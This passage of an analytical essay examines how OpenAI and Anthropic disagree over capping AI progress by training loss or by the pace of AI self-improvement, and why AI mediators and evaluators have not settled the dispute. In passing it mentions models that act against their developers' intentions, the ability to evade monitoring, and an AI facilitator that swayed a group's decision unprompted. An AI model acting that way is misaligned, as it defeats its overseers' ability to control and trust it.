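Kaplan's other two objections are harder to test in advance. First, a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Second, a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI could accept that evidence and still think the danger is manageable.

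The companies' beliefs may be closer than the exchange suggests. By Kaplan's account, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track loss alongside overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither is defending loss as the only measure. A good mediator could have recorded this agreement early and moved the discussion on to which other measures to use.

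The rest is a *planning disagreement*, which would remain even if everyone agreed about perplexity. OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI becomes, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on how fast AI can improve itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, set speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and control the pace of the most advanced models. According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter about the essay, Anthropic has started waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

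These plans are compatible. Two companies could agree to stop at a limit on loss or on overall ability, whichever comes first, and to observe a waiting period. If a company made its loss look worse to avoid the first limit, the limit on ability would still apply. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan also thinks the additional measures could work together with Amodei's plan. Yang and Nyarko's mediator found this kind of bargain for people selling a web domain. The terms would be fairly easy to draft, but someone would have to choose the numbers and check that both companies kept to them.

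### Whether AI has mediated any of this

I know of no public report that an AI system mediated between the companies. I relied on their own posts and on news coverage from September to early December 2026, and did not search specifically for mediation tools. The companies could also have used one in private talks without anyone mentioning it.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, argues for speeding up the development of AI applications that would help humanity survive, including tools for negotiation and for verifying treaties. Its reasoning is close to that of ARCHES. If dangerous abilities and helpful tools both come from progress in AI, it matters which arrives first, and the paper treats that order as something people can change.

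Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors. They would check its safety practices, report incidents, and monitor figures such as the share of its AI research done by AI. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to a deal to test each other's models.

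Evaluators like these are the closest real equivalent to the trusted third party in ARCHES. They can tell outsiders what one company is doing, whereas the third party in the ARCHES scenario helps two companies settle their disagreement about whose approach is better, so that they can merge.

### Do the tools not fit, or do rivals not want them?

AI mediators may be absent because current ones would not have helped much. The Habermas Machine writes statements that people can endorse, which these companies can already do without it. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and Kaplan is "eager to collaborate on shared measures". The companies still need measurements, thresholds and a way to catch cheating. The mathematical protocols for reaching agreement would not help much either, because a question like whether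 reinforcement learning will lead to a catastrophe has no past answers to check.

The other explanation is that rivals lack the trust or the incentive to use a mediator, however good. A lot of evidence supports this.

The mediator would need a language model, and the companies with the strongest models are parties to the dispute or compete with them. Google DeepMind, for example, built the Habermas Machine. OpenAI would have good reason to worry about sharing confidential information with a mediator that runs on Claude, and Anthropic about one that runs on GPT. An open model that both could inspect would be easier to trust, although the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues showed that a facilitator can change a group's decision without being instructed to.

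The information is also valuable. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki says publishing the perplexity figures took some thought because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. A mediator that kept such figures secret could encourage companies to share more, but the companies would be trusting it with trade secrets and could not undo a leak.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint is built from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged victims are the companies' paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made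 illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The suit may fail, but if public essays can become evidence, a company's lawyers would probably not want a complete record of what each side told a mediator and which terms it accepted.

This may explain the form of the proposals. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that each lab could adopt individually. Companies that publish their own limits and hope others will follow don't need a mediator and are harder to accuse of a secret deal. But they lose the main advantage of a deal, which is that each company can make its restraint conditional on the others'.

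Commercial interests make these disagreements harder to resolve. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A leading company may benefit if everyone slows down, just as a company that is behind may benefit from a measure that makes its rival stop first. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but a rival cannot easily tell whether it is, and neither could a mediator that knows only what the two sides say.

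Anthropic also has a principled reason to want to stay ahead. In the second essay, Amodei argues that responsible practices spread because other companies copy them, and that this works better when the responsible company is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In Critch and Krueger's scenario, each developer holds a very similar belief, that the world is safer if it is the one that wins. Neither company has proposed to test this belief, and a shared measure of perplexity wouldn't test it.

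I think the lack of trust and incentive explains more than the limits of the tools. If the tools were the main problem, I would expect the companies to have hired a human mediator instead, and there is no public sign of one. But a better tool could remove some of the reasons for distrust. For example, an AI inspector could examine both companies' training records, report only whether each had stayed within an agreed limit, and then delete what it had read. Each company would first need good evidence that the inspector could not leak its secrets or miss its rival's cheating. The companies would probably also need legal permission to agree on a limit.
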